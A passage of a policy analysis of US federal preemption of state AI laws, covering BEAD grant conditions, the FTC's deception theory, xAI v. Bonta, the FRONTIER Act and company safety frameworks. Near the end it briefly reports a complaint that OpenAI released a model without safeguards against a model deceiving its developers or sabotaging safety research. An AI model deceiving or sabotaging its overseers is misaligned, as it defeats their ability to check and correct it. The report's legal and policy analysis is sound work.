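The states' better argument is that Congress never attached this condition. The BEAD statute sets each state's share by a formula based on homes without broadband. The NTIA approves how a state plans to spend its share, and unused money goes back through the same formula. The administration relies on phrases in the approval section such as "in the public interest", reasoning that AI creates demand for fast networks and that state AI laws reduce that demand. McGrail, who works for an advocacy group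 that supports AI safety laws, replies that the agency could use the same reasoning to punish states for regulating cryptocurrency.

The Supreme Court requires conditions on grants to be unambiguous, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI. By contrast, the last version of the 2025 moratorium would have put the condition in a statute and applied it only to states that took a share of $500 million in new money. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against a comparable attempt by the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law to get transport grants. The court held that this requirement exceeded the department's powers, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending.

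States would find it harder to win that argument over BEAD. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states cannot argue that a decision was arbitrary. It also sent challenges to a single court in Washington, DC, which must uphold the NTIA's decisions unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could answer that a condition Congress never authorised is not a decision under the statute, but McGrail notes that the Supreme Court has recently kept that exception narrow.

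The states have the better reading of the statute but may struggle to get a judge to apply it. Even a state that expects to win could wait years for its money, and Bullock thinks that prospect alone could discourage some legislatures.

For all other agencies, the order covers discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government sends to state and local governments. Each grant has its own statute, and some give the agency wide discretion, so no single court ruling would settle them all.

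### The FTC's theory about deceptive AI

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

1. AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers that serve the customers' own aims.
2. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other aim deceives them, which breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act.
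3. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with federal law.

A model's unintentional errors don't count as deception under the FTC's proposed policy statement. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but not in small print, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The law firm reports that the commission discusses both Colorado's original act and its 2026 replacement. The commission objects that the replacement may leave developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and that developers might adjust their models to protect themselves.

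Disclosure weakens the claim that obeying Colorado's law requires deception. Suppose the company that sells hiring software to the Denver employer drops a factor from its rankings because the factor disadvantages women without predicting job performance. The company can comply without deceiving anyone by telling employers what it changed. Colorado's law did not require secrecy, so any deception from hiding the change would be the company's own choice. Bullock adds that the original act covered only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could not have required a false output unless some other valid law already did.

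Arnold & Porter describes the commission's best available reply. Even if developers can obey both laws, a state law could make secret steering more likely, because developers might find it hard to disclose such adjustments fully, and this could make the law an obstacle to federal purposes. Arguments from broad purpose like this one have fared badly since *Virginia Uranium*, and this one also depends on a prediction about how companies would behave.

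In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the privacy group EPIC mainly objects that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, which it has repeatedly declined to do, and that obeying a state law can't be deceptive because reasonable consumers expect companies to follow the law. The second argument proves less than EPIC claims, since consumers can expect a company to obey the law and still be misled about a particular product. EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is an unfair practice under Section 5, as the commission suggested in the Rite Aid case under Biden.

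Groups less friendly to regulation were also critical. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5 as well. It also doubts the first step, because AI companies already warn users about errors. OpenAI, for instance, tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The think tank TechFreedom (2026) had pointed out in March that none of the commission's AI consumer cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, so there was little settled law to summarise. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to drop the proposal, which they said wrongly assumed that AI outputs are inherently neutral.

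The FTC has a stronger tool in its formal rules, which Zweifel-Keegan notes can override conflicting state laws. A federal appeals court upheld one on debt collection in the 1980s because the commission had limited its preemption to direct conflicts with state law. But a new rule would require a long procedure and evidence of specific deception. The commission has at least taken public comments on its statement, which the FDA had not done before *Wyeth*. Its position is still new, though, and Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC used its deception power to preempt a state consumer or civil rights law.

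The FTC's statement was still a proposal on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. Adopting it would not cancel any state law, but companies could cite it in court or fear an FTC suit for doing what a state requires.

### xAI v. Bonta and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits every government in the country, so a change of president does not remove the risk it poses to state AI laws. When a state makes a company publish something, it compels speech, and the result in court often depends on which of three tests the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests.

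| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

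California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources, its rough size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the requirement took effect. It claimed that the law compels speech, destroys its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries.

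On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on what he called "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail later, once the court had a fuller record.

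xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28. In the meantime Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force.

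### What a loss would mean for safety frameworks

A loss for California would threaten other AI laws mainly if the court ruled on free speech grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling on vagueness or trade secrets could end AB 2013 with much less risk to other AI laws. A ruling that applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013's required data summaries would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, because publishing a safety framework requires a company to express more opinion than listing data sources does.

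Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show how courts might rule. The court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested, however, that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. The court also blocked a law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law forced them to "opine" on harmful content, even though the assessments went only to the state.

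SB 53 falls between these examples. A framework is the developer's own policy in its own words, much like an existing moderation policy. But the state chooses the ten topics and defines catastrophic risk, and a developer has to publish its assessment of whether its models pose such a risk. SB 53 sets no standard for a good framework, which makes it easy to satisfy but also easier to defend, since California isn't telling developers what to conclude. New York's demand for detail and Illinois's published audit reports are somewhat more vulnerable to legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message, as a critical audit does.

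If courts struck down the duty to publish a framework, attorneys general could no longer fine a developer for breaking it. Whistleblower protections would probably stand. The effect would vary by state, since a Ninth Circuit ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, including California, but judges in New York and Illinois could rule differently until the Supreme Court settled the matter.

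If xAI wins its challenge to AB 2013, no later president or Congress could reverse the effect with an ordinary statute, because a federal disclosure law would face the same constitutional test. Supporters of AB 2013 told Transformer that they think xAI will probably lose. They have an interest in sounding confident, but Bernal's ruling gives them some support.

### Which state duties are most exposed

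This ranking, from most to least exposed, relies heavily on cases about other subjects. Colorado's case has produced no ruling on the law itself, and the AB 2013 decision is preliminary. The main exceptions are California's election deepfake laws. One judge struck down both the platform law, under Section 230, and a companion ban on distributing such deepfakes, under the First Amendment.

| State duty | Main legal threat | Does the threat depend on the president? | Exposure |
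| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't distribute deceptive political deepfakes | First Amendment; Section 230 for platforms | No | High |
| Publish opinions on contested harms, such as bias | First Amendment | No | High |
| Prevent discriminatory effects | Equal protection suits; the FTC's theory | Largely | Medium |
| Publish safety frameworks and audit results | First Amendment | No | Medium |
| Publish facts about a product, such as data sources | First Amendment; trade secrets | No | Medium to low |
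| Report accidents to the state | First Amendment | No | Low |
| Tell people that AI helped decide their case, and offer human review | Few | Slightly | Low |
| Obey general consumer and civil rights laws | Few | Slightly | Lowest |

Discrimination duties have a middling risk of being overridden because the federal arguments against them are weak or untested, but the federal government is very willing to make them. That risk could fall sharply under a Democratic president, although private companies could still sue. Accident reports rank below frameworks because they mostly cover past events, and so involve facts more than forecasts.

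State rules about what a product does are generally more likely to survive a court challenge than rules about what a company says. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge again refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that such algorithms are not protected speech. By that reasoning, a state might find it easier to require a safety test than a written statement about safety. But a test requirement costs companies more, so Congress is more likely to expressly override it.

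## Congress and preemption of state AI laws

Judges have to use old statutes to decide whether federal law overrides a state AI law. Congress could settle the question with one sentence of legislation, and some members have been trying to do so since the spring of 2025, but none of their proposals has become law. The first would have blocked almost all state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, while the main bills of December 2026 would let stricter state laws stand.

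### Two failures in 2025

House Republicans passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, but its provisions must affect spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. For example, a state could have subsidised hiring software but not required bias testing.

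The moratorium lost mainly because it offered its opponents nothing in return. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter. She then abandoned the deal because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists.

Cruz then voted to strike the moratorium, as did nearly everyone else who had supported it, so the 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition. The vote shows that this moratorium could not pass, but it does not show how many senators would have accepted a narrower one.

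Republicans tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating new language. Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The annual defence bill looked like a good vehicle because Congress passes one every year, but it needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and congressional leaders left the language out. Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later, so the order was partly a substitute for a statute he could not get.

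### A trade instead of a ban

The White House followed its order with a four-page legislative framework on March 20, 2026, which called on Congress to stop states from enforcing rules on AI safety and discrimination. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators from the states with the leading AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

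Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. Representative Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

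The draft offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state ones. Bullock found that the draft took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. It would also have given CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors, who would check the largest developers every six months. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

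### "Specifically regulating the development"

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes the draft's Section 121, which would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The draft defined development as what a developer does before release, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It exempted general laws and rules on what companies do after release.

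No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had to work out how far it reached. Bullock compares it with two phrases that judges already know. A federal law that overrides state rules "relating to" a subject covers any state rule connected to it. The CAN-SPAM Act overrides only laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can check whether the state law names commercial email.

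Bullock expects judges would have looked at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on some pork sales under a federal law that kept states from regulating slaughterhouses. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it regulated slaughterhouses. A state therefore probably could not have avoided preemption by writing a rule about training models as a rule about selling them.

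On that reading, most of SB 53 would have been preempted, because a safety framework describes how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it. Its requirement to report accidents was more likely to survive, since many accidents happen after release. Illinois's SB 315 would also have lost its audit requirement, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its framework.

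California's AB 2013 is harder to classify than its opponents or defenders tend to admit. It looks like a disclosure rule, because a company can publish a summary of its training data without changing how it trains anything. But Trahan's own office said the draft would override AB 2013, and Bullock agreed that this was almost certain. He said the same of Colorado's 2026 law and parts of Texas's AI act, such as its ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

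Chatbot laws were the hardest to classify as rules on development or deployment. Idaho's law regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, which sounds like deployment, but a judge might treat it as a rule on development if a company can comply only by retraining its model. Legislators in both parties had been passing such laws all year, so the uncertainty gave child safety groups a reason to oppose a bill about catastrophic risks.

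### "New substantive obligations"

Obernolte and Trahan moved the provisions on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. The bill's preemption clause is in Section 9 of the text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers three subjects:

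- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them,
- outside audits and verification of that work, and
- reports of safety incidents to governments.

No state could "adopt or enforce" a rule on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Section 9 preserves general laws, rules on people and companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. The July clause would therefore block far fewer laws than the June one, but it has no end date.

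The word "new" could decide whether SB 53 and SB 315 survive. If it refers only to state laws passed after Congress acted, both laws stand because they were already on the books. If it refers to duties that federal law doesn't already impose, a state could keep only the requirements that match federal ones. Illinois's yearly audit might then survive, because the FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its framework.

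The sponsors intended neither result. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the clause "is aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court might give that some weight, but judges start with the text, which includes the word "new". If the sponsors meant to override existing laws, deleting that word would have made their intent much clearer.

AB 2013 is safer under the July clause because Section 9 covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to catastrophic risks, while AB 2013 requires disclosures about data sources, copyright and personal information. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois should also survive, since they are not among the three subjects.

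| | 2025 moratorium, House version | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws it targets | Most laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Federal rules in return | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | The same, plus emergency orders |
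| SB 53's safety framework | Would fall | Would almost certainly fall | Sponsors want it to fall; "new" leaves doubt |
| SB 315's audits | Would fall | Would almost certainly fall | Sponsors want them to fall; "new" leaves doubt |
| AB 2013's data summaries | Would fall | Would almost certainly fall | Probably stand |
| Child safety rules for chatbots | Most would fall | Unclear | Stand |

Section 9 would stop a state from requiring safety documents, but its text might not stop the state from banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's first RAISE Act would have done. Such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme, and they might win. The June draft would have settled the question in their favour, because its definition of development included deciding whether a model is safe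 enough to deploy.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work under a hostile administration

If the president had signed the July bill on December 20, 2026, its ban on state rules would have applied at once, because Section 9 sets no later date. The Commerce Department would have had until June 18, 2027 to issue minimum standards for safety frameworks, and large developers would have had until December 20, 2027 to publish their frameworks. If courts had read Section 9 as its sponsors do, then for the first year nobody could have enforced a duty to publish a framework. The same gap in enforcement arose with Vermont's food labels in 2016.

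A later administration could also narrow the federal rules to cover fewer developers. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce official raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers it covers. The official is supposed to keep covering every developer whose work poses catastrophic risk, and would have to seek public comment. Still, an official who thought the risk was exaggerated could exempt many companies, and the states could not step in.

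The bill's sponsors included some protection against a president who loses interest in enforcing it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day when developers break the federal rules. But under the bill's section on outside assessments, a state's suit has to wait if the Justice Department brings its own over the same violations, so a Justice Department friendly to a developer could sue first and settle for a small amount.

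The bill would also limit presidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of that risk in any other way. This would have made it harder for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to shut down Fable 5 by letter, as he did in June. An administration could still claim another reason for acting, such as keeping software from a foreign rival.

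### The case for one national standard

Bullock gives the most careful argument for federal rules, although he opposed the June draft. He argues that AI may soon pose serious national security risks that only the federal government has the expertise and authority to handle. Agencies take years to build that capacity, so he thinks Congress should start before it is needed. A state can require an audit, but a New York financial regulator will struggle to supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. If Congress does nothing, he expects officials to keep improvising, as they did with Fable 5.

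National rules are also fairer to voters outside the strictest state. If frontier developers follow that state's rules nationwide, legislators in Sacramento or Albany can set the terms for Texans who never voted for them. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act stressed predictability as well. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on."

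Most of these arguments support a federal law but not a ceiling on state rules. Congress could give the Commerce Department more staff, licensed auditors and a lawful way to stop a dangerous model while still letting states require more. Only the arguments about uniformity and about voters in other states support a ceiling, and the three state frontier laws are already much alike. Differences between state laws cost more in hiring software, but the FRONTIER Act would leave state hiring laws alone.

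A federal ceiling on state AI rules makes more sense as protection against laws that states might pass next. If a state banned a model as too dangerous and the developer could not block access only in that state, one state court would in effect decide for the whole country. Supporters of uniform rules could fairly argue that Congress should make a decision that large.

### The case for state authority

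Congress is much slower than the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. States had passed more than a hundred AI laws by then. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that a freeze would block the stronger laws he expects states to pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. If Congress then failed to update its own law, the country could be stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026.

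The federal proposals also draw heavily on state law. Trahan and Obernolte borrowed from California's SB 53 because it was already written and companies were already complying with it. A federal ceiling on state AI rules would end the kind of state experiments that the proposals borrowed from.

State laws are also a hedge against changes in Washington. Bullock points out that Lutnick, whose department would run the federal scheme, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Bullock still thinks a statute would be worth having because later officials could use it. That is a good argument if states can act in the meantime, but if federal law capped what states could require, there would be little enforcement until those officials took office.

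Relying on state authority also leaves gaps, because only three states have frontier AI laws. People in the other 47 are protected only to the extent that developers follow those laws nationwide. A federal floor would cover people in every state and leave the three states' laws in place.

Bullock takes a middle position. He would accept Congress overriding the state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports if it replaced them with stronger federal versions, and he thinks most AI safety groups would support that trade or stay neutral. The July clause comes close to this, though he also wanted somewhat stronger federal powers.

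### Trahan's move to a floor

In November 2026 Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that does not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Under this version, SB 53 and SB 315 would remain in force wherever they are stricter than the federal rules, and developers would have to meet both the state and federal rules.

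Under a federal floor, it is easy to tell which deadline is stricter but harder to tell which fine is. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill capped fines at $1 million for each day a violation continues. If Illinois counts a ten-day repeat violation once, its maximum is $3 million and the federal maximum is $10 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation, so a state court might allow more.

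Neither California's law nor the July bill is stricter overall, partly because they use different size thresholds. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill's main duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and earned $60 million would owe the bill's main duties but not California's heaviest ones. An established company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years would owe California's heaviest duties but not the bill's main ones.

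If Congress required a comparison of whole state and federal laws, the result would depend on which differences counted most, and a state could lose a strict reporting deadline because its law had narrow coverage. Comparing the laws one duty at a time avoids this. For example, a developer can meet a state's three-day reporting deadline and also publish what the federal rule requires, so both duties can stand.

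If Congress preempts state AI laws, who decides which ones survive matters as much as the test they apply, because a federal agency's answer could change with each president. Courts are slower, but their rulings don't change every four years. The safest wording for the states would let them add any requirement that a developer can meet alongside the federal one. A judge would then have to decide only whether a company can obey both laws, which courts do routinely, and nobody would need to rank the two laws.

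### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then lose the budget procedure they used for the moratorium, because it requires a majority in each chamber. They will also lose control of committees and which bills reach a vote. Smith concludes that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

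A Democratic Congress is very unlikely to pass a law that only bars stricter state rules, but a federal minimum that states could exceed would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Although Trump spent a year campaigning against state AI laws, his administration has become much more willing to control the most capable models. He might sign a strong federal law, but he would probably want some preemption in return. If neither side gives way, no federal law passes and the state laws continue as they are.

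Smith notes that AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign, so the election is poor evidence of what voters want on preemption. A poll for *Transformer*, an AI newsletter, published in early December 2026 and reported by Hashim and colleagues, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The newsletter's summary doesn't give the sample or the question wording. The result also doesn't show voters' views on preemption, because someone who wants slower AI might want strict state laws, a strict federal law or both.

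The results of any poll on preemption would also depend heavily on its wording. "Should there be one national standard for AI?" and "Should Congress stop your state from regulating AI?" can describe the same bill, but many people would probably say yes to the first and no to the second. Legislators should put little weight on a poll result reported without the wording of the question.

### The last weeks of this Congress

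Two stronger proposals joined Trahan's revised bill in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

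Hashim and colleagues report that neither proposal would preempt stronger state laws, and they call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Setting only a federal minimum also makes slow federal rules less dangerous. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but state laws would apply throughout that time.

None of the three is close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse then, including the July FRONTIER Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of that bill's sponsors, had pushed for a committee session on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's record from that month shows no action after the bill was referred to committee. Preemption could realistically pass before January only as part of a bill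 that has to pass, and that approach failed in December 2025 with the same Republican majorities.

A ceiling is most likely to return in 2027 through the narrow trade that Bullock described, because Democrats could defend it as an exchange of state rules for stronger federal ones. Obernolte is still negotiating, and every version he has sponsored has included a ceiling. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are therefore at more risk from Congress than most state AI laws, because Congress already has a replacement for them. Colorado's law, AB 2013 and the chatbot laws have no federal substitute on offer, and after July even the main preemption bill did not preempt them.

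## Company safety commitments when federal policy changes

While Congress argued over preemption, the largest AI developers kept writing most of the rules that limited their own work. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Many of those rules began as promises to governments, including a US administration that has since left office.

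### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed, for example, to test their own models for flaws by attacking them, to protect model weights from theft, and to share information about risks. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

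OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress that October, ahead of an AI safety summit in Britain, and described a Preparedness Framework it was developing, which became its main safety document. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments, according to Open Philanthropy. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below limits it had set.

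Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order three weeks before the Paris summit. Both sets of promises remained in place because they didn't depend on the order. Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies published or revised their frameworks around the time of the summit, even though the administration that had backed the process had left office.

### How far companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had published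 the evidence itself.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off for evidence, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Their other figures support 17%, since eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three requirements, and the remaining two can only have met one each.

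Some of these scores are easy to misread. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they had no models that generate either. A company that guards its model weights well also has good reason not to publish how, so a low score for weight security may not mean weak security.

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, 20 days before Trump took office, so their scores don't cover any change in compliance under him. For the average company, they found evidence of compliance with only about half of its promises, even though Biden, who had asked for the promises, was still in office. Weak compliance in 2025 or 2026 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the change of president was the cause.

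*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) audits the safety frameworks that followed Seoul, comparing those of twelve developers with 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The audit measures how much the documents commit companies to, so a company could score better or worse than its actual safety practices would merit.

### When companies changed their frameworks

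If federal policy drove company promises, the frameworks should have become weaker soon after January 2025. The dates fit competition between companies better.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each reserved the option to do less on safety if their rivals do less. In October 2024, when Biden was still president, Anthropic revised its policy to allow itself to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to say so publicly and check that the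 change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

These clauses rest on the argument that one company's restraint achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway. That argument is sound but incomplete, because each company judges for itself whether its rivals have fallen short, and three companies with similar clauses could each relax its commitments in response to the others.

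xAI was simply late. It had signed at Seoul, published a draft for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final version, and published one that August.

The change most clearly connected to federal policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training, on its own if necessary, until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic blamed the pace of its competitors and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to bind every company, but no federal rule had followed. The failure of Congress and two presidents to create one contributed to the decision. Trump's revocation of Biden's order would not explain it, since that order never required safeguards.

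| Date | Change | What it mostly tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows itself to relax if rivals do | Competition |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind ties some measures to what others do; xAI publishes a draft | Competition and the Seoul deadline |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its own clause on rivals | Competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to hold back alone | Competition and federal inaction |
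| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for regulators | State and European law |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training twice | What its own models had done |

The last column is a judgement about motives, and companies don't always give their real reasons. The dates are more certain, and they show that companies loosened their promises under Biden as well as Trump.

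### How SB 53 changes the incentive

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can now also be fined for breaking its framework, but it can still remove a commitment from the framework if it publishes the change within 30 days.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release. On March 1 it deletes the promise, on March 2 it releases a model without the test, and on March 31 it publishes the new framework with an explanation. It has arguably complied with the law throughout. Anthropic's February 2026 change shows that the law allows a company to make a large retreat from its commitments as long as it discloses the change.

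A company can also limit what it promises in the document it uses to comply with the law. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under California law and also uses it for the European code of practice. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

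OpenAI reasonably explains the split by noting that its own definitions of catastrophic risk differ from the legal ones. But the split puts its most demanding promises in a document that California probably can't enforce directly. In the legal document, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by a "holistic judgment". The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. OpenAI left the clause about rivals out of this document and in the Preparedness Framework, where changing a safeguard carries much less legal risk.

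This and xAI's bare framework suggest that the law has made companies more careful about which promises they put in writing, but not necessarily more careful with their models.

### SB 53's first complaint

The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

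OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

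I can't tell from the wording OpenAI and its critics quote whose reading is right, but a company that explains its framework on the day it releases a model is in effect interpreting legal rules it wrote itself. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

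Even so, the complaint shows that an outside group that finds a difference between a release and a published promise can now tell a public official that the difference is illegal, whereas before January 2026 it could only have told reporters.

### The Hugging Face incident

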